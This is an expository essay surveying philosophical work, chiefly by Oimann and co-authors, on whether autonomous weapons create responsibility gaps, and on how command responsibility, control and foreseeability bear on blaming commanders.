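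The scans, usable for 23 people, showed no reliable difference between commanding a human, commanding a robot and relaying an order. People who commanded a human had weaker responses to the victim's pain in some brain regions than people in an earlier study who had delivered the shocks themselves. A more specific measure of the brain's response to other people's pain did not clearly differ between these two groups. A second study, which used EEG, found no difference in the sense of agency between commanders and intermediaries, whether a robot or a human carried out the order. There is therefore some evidence that distance from the act dulls a commander's reaction, but little evidence that replacing the soldier with a robot dulls it further.

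### Responsibility for the outcome and for the deployment

The joint paper's main philosophical argument concerns delegation. When an officer delegates a task to a soldier and it ends badly, the soldier is responsible for what he did, and the officer shares some of the responsibility. A machine can't bear the soldier's share, so when an officer delegates the task to a machine, either the officer bears all the responsibility or nobody bears part of it.

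Oimann and Salatino think a complete transfer is not feasible because it involves two kinds of responsibility. Outcome responsibility is moral responsibility for the harm that resulted, and deployment responsibility is moral responsibility for deciding to use a machine that might cause harm. The commander seems to have deployment responsibility, but closing the gap as pessimists understand it would require the commander to take on all the outcome responsibility too. Oimann and Salatino call the part that does not pass to the commander residual responsibility, and conclude that the pessimists' gap seems "inherently unsolvable".

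In the case of the surrendering soldiers, this would mean the commander can be to blame for sending the aircraft but not fully responsible for the soldiers' deaths. Himmelreich holds a similar position, but he thinks responsibility for the risk is enough to defeat the argument for a gap, whereas Oimann and Salatino think a gap remains.

They mention a reply by Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who reject what they call the "deficit conception" of responsibility gaps. On this conception, a human pilot would deserve a certain amount of blame for the bombing, people deserve less when a machine does it, and the difference is missing blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see no good reason to judge the actual case by the imagined human one, so if the people actually involved deserve less blame, then less blame is appropriate.

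Oimann and Salatino do not answer this reply, and it is harder to reject because Oimann had said in her review that responsibility does not come in a fixed amount. One could restate their argument without amounts by saying that somebody is responsible for the deployment but nobody is responsible for the deaths. One would then have to explain why a commander who knowingly took the risk is not also responsible for the deaths, and the distinction between the two kinds of responsibility does not explain this.

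### Why feelings do not settle the matter

Oimann and Salatino deny that holding commanders responsible is unfair or pointless merely because commanders feel less responsible than they should and the public does not fully blame them. Whom people blame and how responsible commanders feel are questions for psychology, while who can rightly be held responsible is a question for moral philosophy. How an officer feels does not settle whether that officer is guilty. Oimann and Salatino return to Yamashita, whose conviction was controversial because his control and knowledge were in doubt, and nobody thought his responsibility depended on his feelings.

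They add that armies hold commanders responsible for human subordinates so that commanders supervise them properly, and that this purpose applies equally to machines. This is a good reason to have the rule, but it does not show that a particular commander deserves blame. Oimann had made much the same objection to compensation schemes in 2023.

Psychology still matters to Kneer and Christen, because a rule that ignores how people behave may backfire. They worry mainly that if the law treats a machine as a subordinate, officers may find it easier to scapegoat the machine and may therefore use machines too often. They cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to humans. In their own survey, however, the general attracted more blame for sending the robot than for sending Woods. Scapegoating is a real danger if people blame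 robots at all, but it is uncertain whether an officer would receive less blame by choosing a robot over a human pilot.

Oimann and Salatino also argue that policies work better and earn more trust when they fit how people think, and that moral theories grow partly out of people's intuitions. Their example is command responsibility, which developed after the Second World War, when many acts that people found morally repugnant were not yet crimes under international law.

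They conclude that command responsibility for LAWS looks sound in theory and faces serious problems in practice, but that these problems alone do not rule it out. Their case for its soundness in theory relies heavily on people's willingness to treat machines as subordinates and to blame commanders. By their own argument, this willingness cannot show that commanders are responsible. They also leave Oimann's earlier doubts about training and prediction unanswered. Those doubts concern control and knowledge, the two requirements disputed in Yamashita's case.

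## Whether responsibility requires control: the papers with Tollon and Lauwaert, 2024 to 2025

Matthias and Sparrow assumed that a person must control a harm to be responsible for it, and Himmelreich accepted this for the sake of argument. Oimann examined the assumption in two papers. She and Fabio Tollon, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, traced the debate about responsibility gaps to an older dispute about what responsibility is. She and Lode Lauwaert argued that people can be responsible for events they set in motion but could no longer control.

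### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, call the debate "old wine in new bottles". The old wine is a dispute that goes back to Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that we must first establish whether a person is responsible, which was thought to depend on free will, and only then ask whether others may blame them. Strawson started from the blaming. He drew attention to "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, and on a common reading of his essay, these attitudes are what responsibility consists in. (He never put it in terms of "holding responsible" himself, and Oimann and Tollon leave open whether the reading is correct.)

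On the response-independent view, a person is responsible because of facts about them, such as how much they controlled and knew, and blame is appropriate only if it matches those facts. On the response-dependent view, our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible.

An obvious difficulty for the response-dependent view is that young children would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. Its defenders usually answer that the reaction must also be fitting. In a note, Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who mistakes a long brown piece of wood in the water for a snake and is afraid. The fear is rational from that person's point of view, but it isn't fitting, because there is no snake.

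Oimann and Tollon then sort Sparrow, Heather Roff, John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld, Johannes Himmelreich, Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh into two camps by the vocabulary they use. Those who base responsibility on capacities like autonomy or control go into the "being" camp, and those who base it on changing social practices go into the "holding" camp.

| | There is a gap | There is no gap |
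|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | nobody | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

Roff argues much as Sparrow does. She separates machine autonomy, the ability to act without anyone's direct influence, from moral autonomy, which weapons lack. The weapons therefore cannot be responsible, and neither can the humans, who lack control. A careless programmer may be partly responsible, but Roff thinks programmers can be blamed for a wrongful act only if they had some knowledge that it would occur.

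Tigard points out that people hold each other responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a sanction, so responsibility is not a single thing that could go missing. Coeckelbergh thinks of responsibility as something we owe *to* other people. He keeps the conditions of control and knowledge but makes them depend on how the situation appears to the person in it, such as the user of a self-driving car.

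Danaher is harder to classify. He uses psychological evidence about the desire to punish, which sounds response-dependent, but he defines moral responsibility by whether someone had the right capacities and used them. Oimann and Tollon therefore put him in the "being" camp, which seems right. Their reason for listing him among those who deny the gap is weaker. They say that the desire to punish could remain unsatisfied even if somebody closed the responsibility gap. That shows that closing one gap need not close the other, but not that Danaher denies either. They introduce his retribution gap as "a more specific case of a responsibility gap", and anyone who believes in the specific case presumably believes in the general one.

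Kraaijeveld also denies the retribution gap, because he thinks our urge to punish is a poor guide to who deserves punishment. Oimann and Tollon place him in the "being" camp partly because he says we can exert a kind of control over such urges. But he means control by the people who blame, while Matthias and Sparrow were asking about control by the person blamed.

### The empty position

Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believes in responsibility gaps and also thinks that holding responsible comes first. They consider this combination highly improbable, because people who see our practices as adaptable will tend to treat a gap as a practical problem that the practices can adjust to.

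The position doesn't look that improbable once the view includes fittingness. Suppose our practices treat blame as fitting only when its target had some control over the harm. After an autonomous weapon kills the surrendering soldiers, people want to blame someone, but nobody is a fitting target. On a response-dependent view, that would be a responsibility gap, and it would last as long as the practices did. People could change the practices, but that is not easy to do on purpose.

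A related proposal is to change the concept of responsibility itself. Oimann and Tollon mention a 2022 paper by Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler, who want to ask what role responsibility *should* play in our reasoning instead of what role it does play. The people who use the concept then decide its content. This is compatible with Himmelreich's place in the "being" camp, since choosing what a word will mean is different from applying it to whomever the public blames. But a new concept would close Sparrow's gap only if it still made somebody answerable for the deaths, as he wanted responsibility to do.

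### What the diagnosis explains

Surveys like Kneer and Christen's, in which people blame robots, are a problem for everyone in the table. Those who think being responsible comes first have to explain why these reactions are mistaken. The problem is bigger for those who think holding someone responsible comes first, because on their view responsibility consists in such reactions. Oimann and Tollon say that people like Tigard should therefore take seriously the question of whether to blame robots. They add that nobody has seriously considered it, but their note lists several exceptions, including a paper by Tigard.

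Oimann and Tollon "remain agnostic" about whether gaps exist and whether anyone can close them, since their argument doesn't depend on it. They reject the idea that engineers could solve the problem by making systems transparent. They recommend that the two camps consider Michael McKenna's "conversational" theory, on which being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other. They also recommend that everyone discuss particular systems instead of autonomous weapons and cars in general. Finally, they want those who believe in gaps to restate their case, because the many published objections have gone largely unanswered.

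Their diagnosis explains well why Sparrow and Tigard have so little to say to each other. It doesn't explain why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree. Both think being responsible comes before being held responsible, but they differ over what a commander controls and whether that control is enough for responsibility. Most of the argument about weapons has been about control in this way. Even if Strawson's question were settled in favour of the response-independent view, we would still not know whether the commander is to blame for the soldiers' deaths.

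### Lauwaert and Oimann against the control requirement

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (February 2025), Lauwaert and Oimann name Matthias and Sparrow as opponents and argue that autonomous AI need not create a responsibility gap. The chapter is based partly on three works that Lauwaert published alone in 2019 and 2021, including an article about who is responsible for the crimes of LAWS. Some of the chapter's argument is therefore probably older than Oimann's 2023 review.

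They first separate a gap from mere ignorance. Someone who steps in chewing gum can't find the person who dropped it, but that person exists and is to blame. In a gap, there is no such person. They treat the problem of many hands as a kind of ignorance too. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, several people had contributed, including a crew member who was asleep while the doors stood open. Lauwaert and Oimann say that several people were responsible and that the difficulty is to find out who was responsible for what. (In 2023, Oimann had said that even a complete investigation would not solve the problem of many hands.)

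In their view, three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible for a result:

1. The person helped to cause it.
2. The person was able to weigh up reasons and decide, and the decision led to the result.
3. The person knew the relevant facts, including the consequences, or should have known them.

Someone who decides to kill the king fails the second condition if another assassin does it first. A driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule still meets the third, because drivers have a duty to know it.

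Lauwaert and Oimann also require that a responsible person can be affected by blame or punishment, which rules out present machines. They are less dismissive of future ones. They imagine a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with chips that do the same work, and ask whether it is still nonsense to suppose that a robot might feel pain. They don't predict that one will, and add that feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since dogs feel pain too.

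According to Lauwaert and Oimann, Matthias and Sparrow add a further condition, that the person must still have control over events after setting them in motion. Their counterexample is a driver who knows that they have epilepsy. A few minutes into the trip, the driver has a seizure, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver didn't know that a seizure would come, but knew that it might, weighed that risk against the wish to drive, and got into the car. So the driver is responsible, despite having no control at the moment of the crash. (The chapter's own sentence has it that few people would hold the driver responsible, but this must be a slip, because the argument needs the opposite.)

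The example does show that a person can be responsible for a harm without having control when it happens. We can trace responsibility back to an earlier moment when the person did meet the conditions for it, which philosophers call tracing. But Sparrow probably never denied this, since he holds officers responsible for firing artillery shells that nobody can steer. His objection was that an autonomous weapon *chooses* its target, which neither a shell nor a seizure does. The chapter doesn't discuss this reply.

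The child soldier is a better example for that reason. An officer gives a child a weapon to fight the enemy, and the child kills civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann expect few people to blame the child and most to blame the officer, who knew this might happen and could not control it once it began. The child's choice to kill does not clear the officer of blame, so Sparrow's own comparison counts against his argument.

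Both examples share a weakness, though, because we may be blaming the officer and the driver for taking the risk in the first place. It is wrong to arm a child even if the child never fires a shot, and reckless to drive if a seizure is at all likely. Suppose instead that the driver has had no seizures for ten years and a doctor has approved the trip. Many people would then call the crash a terrible accident. And every motorist knows a tyre may burst and kill a cyclist, but we don't usually think a careful motorist deserves punishment when it happens.

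So the principle that those who take a risk are responsible for the result seems plausible mainly for risks that people should not take. A commander who takes such a risk with a LAWS is at least careless, so the case isn't one of Oimann's hard cases. Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that being responsible only makes someone a candidate for punishment, and that a careful commander might deserve none. But they define a candidate as someone it would be right to punish, so to make this reply they would need a weaker notion of responsibility, like the one Simpson and Müller use when they separate responsibility from blame.

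### The commander and the unforeseeable

Lauwaert and Oimann then apply their three conditions to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian. They consider the user the most obvious culprit, though designers and producers might be responsible too. The commander's decision helped to cause the death. The commander was able to weigh the prospect of fewer casualties among their own troops against the danger of war crimes. Nobody could predict when or where the weapon would go wrong, but the kinds of accident are limited, and the commander knew or should have known that killing civilians is one of them.

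They say the same of the occupant of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, which is harder to accept. Someone who knows that such cars sometimes hit cyclists, but buys an approved one and rides in it as instructed, still seems much less blameworthy than the driver with epilepsy. Perhaps commanders are different because they have special duties and training, but then their responsibility depends partly on those duties and not only on the three conditions.

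Lauwaert and Oimann concede that responsibility can shrink when people hand tasks to a machine. A soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a working pistol is responsible for the death. If the soldier instead relies on a drone to find the suspect, and a manufacturing error leads it to the wrong person, most people would hold the soldier less responsible for giving the order to fire. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that responsibility falls to zero when the machine makes all the decisions.

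They conclude only that a lack of control does not by itself create a gap. There may still be one if the consequences were unforeseeable or another condition fails. This concession makes little difference for weapons, because "killing civilians" is so broad a description that almost any wrongful killing by a LAWS would be foreseeable in their sense. It could matter more for a toy or an office program that causes a kind of harm nobody had thought of.

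### Whether a gap would matter

Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that even if there were a gap, it would not necessarily be a moral problem. They consider two purposes of holding people responsible.

One is prevention. We punish a bank robber partly so that there will be fewer robberies. But if a hiring algorithm ignores women's cover letters, a programmer may be able to correct it, and then we don't need to punish anyone to prevent a repeat. They admit that some systems may be too complex for the programmer to find the fault.

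The other is respect for the victim. A criminal treats the victim as someone who doesn't count, and punishing the criminal is a way to reject this publicly. Lauwaert and Oimann agree that showing the victim respect is valuable, but deny that it requires punishment. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier and nobody is responsible, people can still affirm the soldier's worth with a funeral.

Repairing the program is a good answer to a software fault, but Sparrow wanted prosecutions to deter people, and a repair doesn't discourage an army from deploying the next weapon too early. The funeral is a weaker substitute, because people also hold funerals for those who die of old age, so a funeral doesn't express that anyone was wronged. The victim's own side usually arranges it, whereas Sparrow thought that whoever decided on the killing owed the relatives an answer. A public inquiry and an apology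 from the army would come closer. Lauwaert and Oimann claim only that prevention and respect are not enough to make a gap a "moral tragedy", and they still think it desirable to have someone who can be blamed, out of respect for the victim.

### Three tensions with Oimann's other papers

The chapter is hard to reconcile with Oimann and Salatino's view that a commander has deployment responsibility but not all the outcome responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann write that people who take a risk "are responsible for that risk", which sounds like deployment responsibility, and infer that they may be punished if the harm occurs, which sounds like outcome responsibility. This inference needs an argument, because if two commanders take the same risk and only one's weapon kills civilians, they would be equally to blame if they were responsible only for the risk.

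Part of the conflict comes from different standards for closing a gap. Lauwaert and Oimann say that one responsible person is sufficient, while Oimann and Salatino require all the outcome responsibility to pass to the commander. A commander who was partly responsible for the deaths would close the gap by Lauwaert and Oimann's standard but not by Oimann and Salatino's. This difference doesn't resolve the conflict over the narrow gap in Oimann's review, which exists only if *no* individual user is responsible for the outcome. If Lauwaert and Oimann are right about the commander, there is no narrow gap.

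The papers also differ about what a commander must foresee. In 2023, Oimann worried that commanders cannot predict what a LAWS will do, whereas in the chapter they need only foresee the *kind* of harm. The chapter is closer to how we ordinarily judge recklessness, since a drunk driver can be reckless without knowing which cyclist they will hit. But every commander who uses any weapon knows that civilians may die, so foreseeing the kind of harm cannot be enough. The commander also needs some idea of how likely the harm is, which is hard to estimate for a weapon that keeps learning. The 2023 worry therefore remains, as a question about what the commander should have known about that likelihood.

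On retribution, the review held that a thorough solution must make it possible to punish someone, whereas the chapter allows that other responses might do what punishment does. These claims are consistent if they answer different questions, since compensation might fail to close the gap and the gap might still be tolerable. But the review treated the victims' unsatisfied resentment as a serious defect, and the chapter doesn't address what should happen to that resentment.

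Oimann doesn't present these differences as a change of mind in any of the papers. She had a different co-author each time, and the papers overlapped in time, since in September 2024 she and Tollon were already citing her joint work with Lauwaert.

### The thesis and the talks of 2025

Oimann received her doctorate on 9 January 2025, four weeks before the chapter came out. Her thesis, *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare*, examines the responsibility gap in LAWS. Carl Ceulemans, Lauwaert and Stefan Rummens supervised it.

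Later that year, she returned to the neutral approach of the paper with Tollon. In *The Morality of the Use of LAWS*, the abstract of a talk for the Royal Military Academy on 4 November, Oimann (2025) proposed to map the main positions and look for ways to make the discussion more coherent. She described the gap as a situation where no human can be "fully" held accountable. This is closer to the standard she used with Salatino than to the chapter's, where a single responsible person is enough.

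In her December slides, *Ethical dimensions of LAWS*, Oimann (2025) asked who is responsible when something goes wrong and warned that these weapons change how people see their own responsibility. People may offload responsibility onto the machine, or they may feel more responsible than they should, which she linked to moral injury, the lasting distress of people who believe they have done something wrong. Feeling too responsible is the opposite of the danger she and Salatino had emphasised, and it makes sense as a danger only if there is a limit to how responsible the person really is.
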